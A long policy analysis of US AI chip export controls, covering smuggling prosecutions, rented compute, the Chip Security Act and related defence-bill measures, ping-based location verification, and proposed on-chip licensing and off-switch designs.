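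Other cases are smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* reports that prosecutors in Florida charged four more people over exports of Nvidia chips.

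Sellers' checks sometimes work. The Daily Signal described a criminal complaint against three people who allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million through companies in Thailand. Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities, and the deal collapsed by February 2024. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia cited the case as proof of its due diligence. The buyers in that case were outsiders. A seller's checks offer much less protection when an insider helps deceive the compliance staff, as prosecutors allege a co-founder of the manufacturer did in the larger case.

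### Huang's testimony and the dispute over Moonshot

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

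Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips. He also testified that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Prosecutors alleged such diversion five days later. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export violations, The Straits Times reported.

Some senators also blamed the government. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asks why the government let Huang put national security at risk for years.

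In a separate dispute, the White House has alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia denies. Examining a model's weights cannot settle the question, because they contain no reliable record of the hardware used to train it. A Chinese developer may have used smuggled chips, but it may also have used H800s bought in the year when they were legal, H20s or H200s bought under licence, or chips rented in another country. Investigators would need purchase records, data-centre logs or witnesses to establish which it used.

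### Rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import a B200 may be able to rent one in Malaysia. It sends its data and code and receives the trained weights over the internet, while the chip stays in Malaysia. Export law was written for goods, software and technical information that change hands, and BIS has long held that providing computing power as a service is not in itself an export. But there are exceptions, and in May 2025 BIS warned cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer based in China will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

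A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence to buy 10,000 restricted chips, but it can rent all 10,000 without one from an unrelated company that has bought them. Mollman reported that lawmakers worry about remote access as well as smuggling through Southeast Asia.

Closing this gap has disadvantages for the US as well as for Chinese developers, because some Chinese customers who lost access to foreign clouds would turn to smugglers or to Huawei. A cloud provider can check on its customers and disconnect them, which nobody can do with a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre. But a developer needs only a few months of access to train a model, and disconnecting it achieves little once it has downloaded the weights. A licence requirement would also oblige cloud companies to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, and front companies that can fool server manufacturers can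 probably fool them too.

### Do the controls slow China's AI or speed up its chipmaking?

Supporters of the controls can cite Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Domestic suppliers could not fill the gap. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, even if it trains one excellent model.

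Opponents of the controls point to DeepSeek's R1, an excellent model. DeepSeek trained its base model on 2,048 H800s in under two months, and the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. But the H800 was nearly as powerful as an H100 and DeepSeek could buy it legally, so R1 is better evidence of the 2022 loophole than of what a developer can do without good chips. The narrow gap is also hard to interpret, because Chinese developers may have kept up through better algorithms, distillation, smuggled chips or rented ones, and nobody can observe how close they would be if they had been free to buy everything Nvidia makes.

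Huang has argued that the controls failed because they handed the Chinese market to local rivals. He says Nvidia's share of that market fell from 95% to 50% in about four years. Revenue that once went to Nvidia now pays for Huawei's research, and programmers who used to write for Nvidia's software are learning to write for Huawei's. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible, because Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips until the controls began in 2022.

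But the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. When the US allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged purchases, which suggests they would protect Huawei's market whatever US policy was.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines as one policy. A ban on chip sales increases demand for Huawei's products, but Huawei can supply more only if Chinese factories expand, which requires advanced machines that mostly come from the Netherlands, Japan and the US. While factories cannot expand, Huawei can sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia competes, and the ban mainly leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips. Higher revenue and guaranteed customers will help Huawei and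 its suppliers more as they learn to build the machines themselves. Low and colleagues expect commercial Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. If they are right, the ban will do more harm to Chinese developers than good to Chinese chipmakers for a long time. Faster progress with older machines would shorten that period.

### The bills in the 2027 defence act

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. It includes the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

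The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports, which until now the executive branch has decided alone. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January, Congress would have 30 days to review a licence and could block it, much as it can with arms sales. A president could no longer reopen Blackwell sales by announcement, as Trump did with the H200. The ban is short for chip policy. If it took effect at the end of 2026, it could expire in mid-2028, about three and a half years after Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips.

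The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. The Business Times names ASML among the firms whose sales lawmakers want to stop. The US has influence over foreign toolmakers because their machines contain American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said negotiators had softened the act but that it would still ban US technology in several critical tools that companies may now export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). If the argument about factory capacity is right, the act matters more in the long run than the ban on Blackwell sales. It also depends more on other governments, whose companies would lose sales.

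McGuire said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would close the gap for rented computing. The Chip Security Act would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling.

When lawmakers moved in July to add the three measures to the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia has also opposed such legislation. In 2025, with White House support, it persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The Business Times attributes the change of mood to the Senate hearing and to Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

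When these reports appeared, both chambers still had to pass the negotiated text of the bill and send it to the president. The House had passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported on 8 December that the House could vote that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the export controls within days.

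## Checking where chips are: location verification

Once a chip has left the United States, the Commerce Department has few ways to find out where it is. It can send an inspector, but a buyer might fool the inspector with dummy servers, which were allegedly used in the Super Micro case. Location verification would give officials evidence from the chip itself. The leading proposal is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server in a known place.

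### How a reply limits the distance

Advanced AI chips already hold a unique secret key, which they use to prove their identity to other computers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how a network of trusted "landmark" servers could use that key to check a chip's location. One check, or ping, would work like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a timer.
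2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server turns the delay into a maximum distance.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

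A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is therefore no more than about 1,000 km away.

Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. China's nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds even over a straight cable. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China, but the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Sumatra.

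In practice, indirect cable routes, busy networks and the time the chip takes to sign all delay the reply, making the chip look farther away than it is. None of them can make it look nearer, because no reply can travel faster than light. If a reply from Johor takes 25 milliseconds because of congestion, the server can try again and keep the fastest result. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, cannot reply over fibre in less than 38 milliseconds. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that speed. A reply within 10 milliseconds would then place the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

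### Estimating a more exact position

A regulator who wants to know more than a chip's maximum distance can estimate its position from typical network delays. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) reports that delay and distance are strongly correlated on the internet, and cites a technique that can locate machines to within a few hundred metres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine the delays from several landmark servers to find a chip's most likely position.

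But position estimates are easier to manipulate than the maximum distance. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private high-speed fibre to shorten the delay, or a roundabout route to lengthen it. Either can shift the estimated position. A test that only checks whether the reply arrived within 10 milliseconds is less vulnerable, because extra delay makes the chip fail and even fast fibre cannot carry a signal faster than light.

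Estimates of how precisely pings can locate a chip differ. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts that they would identify only the country in most cases, though a very close server could do much better. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). That distance corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, so this accuracy requires a server close to the data centre and a fairly direct connection.

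The accuracy a regulator needs depends on how close the chip is to the border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip's reply took little more than a millisecond. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmark servers near places with a high risk of smuggling.

### Copied keys and silent chips

The timing doesn't show where the chip is if someone has copied its key, because an ordinary computer in Johor could then sign the replies while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that someone with the chip might be able to extract the key using laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes. Every chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one, but this might still be worthwhile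 for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint, based on its physical characteristics, instead of a stored key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that better physical protection for the key would also help. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements without touching any chip.

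A simpler option for smugglers is to keep the chip offline. Ping-based verification does not disable a chip that fails to answer, so the chip would work normally in a Chinese data centre with no connection to the landmark servers. Chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot answer either.

A chip's failure to respond to a location check is still useful evidence if the regulator keeps a register of chips. If a company has registered 10,000 chips in Johor and 3,000 never respond, inspectors know where to go. Missed checks could expose a front company before its next order, though they would not recover the missing chips.

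Some chips will stop responding to location checks for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 annually. Regulators would need proof that those chips had failed, or owners could report smuggled chips as broken.

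Manufacturers could add ping-based verification to older chips through a software update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that regulators would have to find existing chips through owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers before retrofitting them. New chips with built-in mechanisms would take more than a year to make up most of the world's AI compute. Neither approach affects a Chinese company that rents chips abroad, because those chips stay where they are supposed to be.

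### Audits, certification and GPS

Inspectors can locate a chip more precisely than a ping can, but they can confirm its position only for the day they visit. A certification from the owner costs less than an inspection but is easier to falsify. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is precise outdoors but works poorly in data centres, where walls and metal racks block the satellite signals.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Effect on privacy | Main weakness |
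|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | Usually the country; better with a nearby server | Under $1 million for chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Shows approximate location but not the chip's work | Copied keys and offline chips |
| On-site audit | Exact on the day | High, because inspectors must travel and check equipment | Inspectors enter the building and see its records | Dummy equipment or advance warning |
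| Owner certification | As good as the owner's records | Low | Little information leaves the company | Dishonest or careless owners |
| GPS | Within metres outdoors, unreliable indoors | Receivers and antennas for the machines | Shows a precise position | Easy to block and possible to fake |

The ping costs are estimates that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Even the highest annual figure equals the price of only about 31 eight-chip servers at $400,000 each. That figure excludes the cost of inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

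*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the cost of tracking chips as "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that a central ping system, with physical inspections to investigate leads, would be the most robust practical approach. But it also finds "significant shortcomings" that it says have received too little attention.

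Audits and pings can cover each other's weaknesses. Serial numbers may be on stickers attached to empty machines, so an inspector gets better evidence by asking a running chip to sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings all the time and saving on-site visits for risky exports and unexplained failures. Remote video inspections would cost less than visits, but an owner could stage the scene or fake the video with AI.

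Their most unusual suggestion is to ask an owner to return randomly chosen chips. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a nearby US embassy or trade office, too little time to bring it back from another country unnoticed. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but CSET considers pings more robust than inspections by post. Returning chips tests the hardware directly, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

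### What the Chip Security Act requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The original text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required location verification. A July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), added audits and certification as alternatives.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which had given the bill new urgency. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), sponsors present the bill as supporting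 President Trump's AI Action Plan.

In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding another version of the act to the annual defence bill. The negotiators who put the act into the final bill may have changed its details.

The June version covers the chips and servers that export rules classify as 3A090 and 4A090, some related products, and close equivalents. It applies only to products for data centres and exempts ordinary central processors, network switches and anything in the US. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a country under a US arms embargo or another country the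 Secretary names.

Commerce could accept any of these mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product

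Certification requires the Secretary to find that the US company or its subsidiaries keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could meet this condition, but a manufacturer that sells servers to a Malaysian buyer and loses control of them could not.

The Commerce Department would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days and propose regulations within 270 days. Lawmakers weakened several provisions over the three versions. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first two.

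| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Within one year, as far as consistent with Commerce's recommendations |
| Reports to BIS of possible diversion or tampering | Commerce must set up the duty within 180 days | Commerce must do so within one year | Commerce may include the duty in its final rule, due within one year |
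| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

If Commerce uses all the time available, stronger mechanisms could arrive about four years after the act becomes law. Companies would also have a reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure under the reporting rule.

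The June version would let the Secretary verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of each chip's location and user. Companies could be required to supply this information. The CAIS Action Fund argues that the act protects privacy because companies would receive the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Commerce could collect considerably more than those reports, because the Secretary could keep a central record.

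The Secretary could waive any requirement if it put too great a burden on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security. The Secretary would also have to find that other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that the rules don't cover, and give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures justifying the waiver.

Under another clause, the act does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would limit where a chip can work. The act also does not direct the Secretary to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, which makes GPS receivers an unlikely choice. The CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause on kill switches by describing the act as banning them. The clause limits what the act orders the Secretary to require, but does not prohibit companies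 from building such a mechanism.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

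Foster's account relies on one participant's memory, but other evidence supports its basic point. The CAIS Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have made a rudimentary version work on H100 chips.

In December 2025, Nvidia also presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's method measures communication delays between a chip and servers that Nvidia runs, starting with Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to use the software, so it can help an honest company track its chips but will not expose a smuggler who never installs it.

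Nvidia can therefore probably build a mechanism that answers pings, but there is much less evidence that it would work worldwide against owners who tamper with their chips. Trade associations wanted developers to validate the technology at global scale before the law required it. The CAIS Action Fund objects that nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. CSET proposes that companies first choose and test their own methods, after which BIS could make the best ones compulsory. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, because a chip company that tracks its own customers has a conflict of interest.

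The associations also point out that many data centres are not connected to outside networks, often for security. Audits and certification give those sites another way to comply, but regulators would have to rely on inspectors or on the owner's word. If Commerce accepted certification too readily, a smuggler could claim to run an isolated data centre.

Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. A ping does not need access to a customer's data or the ability to stop the chip. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a ping could use the identity checks chips already perform. But any new software that communicates with outside servers can contain flaws. The June version directs Commerce to examine whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

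Some trade groups fear that tracking would make American chips less attractive abroad. Supporters reply that better checks would let the US government approve sales it might otherwise block for fear of smuggling. The June version calls for Commerce to recommend any export rules it could relax for chips with security mechanisms, but does not promise buyers easier access. Foreign customers may accept tracking only if they get that access in return.

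### Criticism that the bill is too weak

FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill as a way to make smuggling harder. Rehman, who has no legal background, supports the bill's aim but thinks it would act too slowly and leave too much to the Commerce Department. The word "periodic" does not guarantee surprise inspections, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. Rehman also wants Commerce to be required to keep the record of chip locations, which could later help governments verify an international agreement on AI.

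The Commerce Department could fix some of these problems in its regulations by requiring random audits, demanding pings from risky buyers and acting before the deadlines. But it could also meet the law's basic requirement with scheduled audits and lenient certification, which would do much less to expose a determined smuggler.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to pass a licence check before connecting.

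## Off-switches and usage licences inside chips

The operating licence that Foster proposes could stop a smuggled chip from working within days or weeks, because the smuggler could not renew the licence. Location checks alone cannot disable a chip. A regulator could also use the licence against lawful owners, for instance to halt the training of a model that had turned out to be dangerous.

### Why designers prefer permission that expires

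*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A refinery's operator wants its shutdown system to work, but the holder of a smuggled chip wants to avoid a shutdown and can block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding the room.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving new permissions. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The regulator can shut down a chip without finding it or sending it anything. However, lawful owners need new permissions for as long as they use their chips, and anything that interrupts the supply has the same effect as a decision to shut the chips down.

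### Petrie's design, step by step

Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks", across each AI chip. Each block controls an operation that the chip cannot do without, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, and works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the operation it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce. The chip's owner passes the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
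3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the operation stops until a new licence arrives.

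The private key creates signatures and the public key can only check them, so someone who reads the public key out of the chip cannot forge a licence. An old licence cannot be reused because it does not match the new random number. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licences a day per block, would use about 3.7 trillion licences in five years. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is roughly 1 in 10²⁶.

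An attacker usually needs only one successful attack to get past a computer system's defences. Petrie's design is meant to give defenders the advantage instead. A chip that adds or routes data wrongly in a few places is useless, so an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. The aim is to prevent anyone, even a secret project with a billion dollars to spend, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

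The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the chip

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting against electrical interference and eavesdropping takes extra circuitry. But even if a hardened block needed four times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2% of the chip, and 2,500 blocks would take up the original 0.5%. Space is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

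The bigger difficulty is that the design exists only on paper. Nobody has shown that a leading chip company can fit thousands of blocks into a real layout without slowing the chip, or that the blocks will not fail and stop a lawful owner's work.

A block that holds no secret can check the authoriser's signature, but it cannot prove which chip it belongs to. A company with 1,000 approved chips could switch off 300 of them and send requests from 300 smuggled chips instead. The authoriser would still limit the company to 1,000 working chips but could not tell which ones they were. Preventing this would probably require the chip's secret identity key, which location checks also rely on.

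### From firmware updates to sealed enclosures

Petrie's blocks are one form of offline licensing, in which a chip needs a licence that permits a set amount of use. The chip can stay offline because its owner can carry requests and licences on a storage device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides such a system into the licence, a meter that counts use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count hours, energy, calculations or transfers to memory. Intel already sells a commercial version, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences that unlock processor features.

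The quickest way to introduce licensing would be through firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes firmware that counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. An example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. Before accepting a licence, the firmware checks that it names the right chip, has the regulator's signature and has a higher number than any licence already used.

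Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the security features this needs. The chip will not start with firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, and it can block a return to older versions. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months of work and a sturdier version six.

The chip would also have to record each used licence in memory that nobody can reset, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If it had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. A regulator who refused to renew a licence might then have to wait up to 18 days for the chip to stop.

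Cluster limits leave each chip working but restrict how many can work together, which would hinder the training of a leading model far more than ordinary use. Under the "fixed set" approach, a manufacturer would group chips into a pod, where they could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. One proposal sets the outside limit at 1 gigabyte a second, whereas an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. Alternatively, each chip could check the identity of the chips it connects to and limit their number, and a regulator could raise or lower that limit.

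Progress in training methods is weakening the case for cluster limits. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A few compromised chips could also act as bridges between pods, so an attacker would not need to defeat the restriction on every chip. Data-centre staff also regularly replace broken chips, which is harder if the manufacturer has fixed which chips belong to each pod.

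The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which inspects everything going in and out. The guarantee processor could cap the compute used to train a model, let a model run only on approved chips, or require several governments to approve a large training run. It could also stop the AI chip if the owner failed to install regular firmware updates, for example every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system that can't be triggered remotely would wipe the keys and could disable the chip permanently.

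The guarantee processor could not detect a user's intentions. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. Ansari adds that the design relies on one processor, which is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through that processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG "conceptual" and recommends developing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel.

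Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist in some working form, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

| Mechanism | What it enforces | What companies would have to build | Readiness (Ansari) |
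|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The chip stops or slows when its licensed use runs out | A firmware update and a service that issues licences | Near-term for licence checks that build on existing security hardware |
| Offline licensing in dedicated circuits, such as Petrie's blocks | The same, with more resistance to physical attack | New circuits in the chip and a service that issues licences | Requires R&D |
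| Cluster limits | How many chips can work together at high speed | Limits inside chips, or in the data centre around them | Speculative inside chips; near-term outside them |
| FlexHEG | Programmable rules on training, use and location | A guarantee processor, a sealed enclosure and software for each rule | Requires R&D |

The mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable today include inspections, power monitoring, cloud providers' records and export controls. None of them can disable a chip that a smuggler already has.

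### Chips the system would miss

Manufacturers cannot add circuits to chips they have already sold, but they can offer new firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That would give a cloud company that buys chips every year a good reason to install it, but would do little about chips that have already reached China illegally.

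Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If companies started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chinese factories may have their own advanced lithography machines by the late 2030s, so regulators might have only a few years in which nearly all the best chips carried the mechanism.

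If the world's total compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before off-switches were introduced would provide only about 2% of it four years later. But most of those chips would still work, and together they could train models as large as the ones they trained when new. An off-switch introduced in 2030 could therefore help control the models of 2034, but it would not prevent anyone from using older chips to train models like those of 2029.

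The mechanism would also have to work on chips from many companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started projects to design their own chips, and a system built around Nvidia's security features might not work on them. The US could impose a common standard on American firms but not on Huawei, whose chips would become more attractive to any buyer who feared a shutdown. Even under a FlexHEG treaty, a country with its own chip factories could gradually withdraw by making chips without the enclosure.

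### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but an off-switch has to work against the owner, who has the chip and can study it for as long as necessary. Ansari quotes a report in which RAND, an American research institute, says that the H100's security features do not protect the chip itself from physical attack.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes several levels of protection. "Tamper-proof" hardware is beyond the abilities and budget of every relevant attacker. "Tamper-resistant" hardware costs more to defeat than some attackers can afford. "Tamper-evident" hardware lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but does not prevent it.

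Much of the existing research concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, but AI chips draw hundreds of watts. An enclosure has to let heat out without leaving an opening for an attacker, and it can keep technicians from making repairs. If false alarms disabled one chip in 100,000 each day, a cluster of 100,000 would lose a chip a day, and each failure could interrupt training.

Chipmakers are making some progress on tamper resistance. In November 2026 AMD introduced chips that will not start if someone removes or tampers with a sensor layer bonded to the back (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). AMD is selling them for uses such as defence, infrastructure and financial technology. They are not data-centre GPUs, and they are meant to protect the customer, but they show that a large manufacturer can sell chips with this kind of protection.

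Ansari argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof hardware. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will comply if tampering costs more than compliance. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat individual chips, but even it would find doing so thousands of times too expensive. Ansari says regulators facing such a state need evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted material. A state that secretly planted a flaw in the design or at the factory would be more dangerous, because the flaw would be in every chip.

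The comparison with nuclear inspection works for a treaty under which countries declare their data centres and let inspectors in, but not for smuggling. Nobody will inspect a hidden chip, so its off-switch has to withstand tampering, not just show signs of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a more modest goal for firmware locks, which is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work while export controls remain in place.

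### Nvidia's case against kill switches

At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Within a week, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a general argument against such features. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the piece, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

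Reber argues mainly that a built-in control that can disable a chip is a security weakness that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit, and a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can bring down a system. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them, and Reber sees no sense in adding a new flaw on purpose. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a shutdown could be dangerous. The company also warns that buyers would lose trust in American technology.

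Reber compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Reber argues that features such as remotely wiping a lost phone are different because they are optional and the user controls them. Nvidia favours software of that kind.

The historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government would have kept copies of the keys so that officials with legal authority could listen in. Researchers found flaws in the chip, the public objected to the surveillance, and few people used it.

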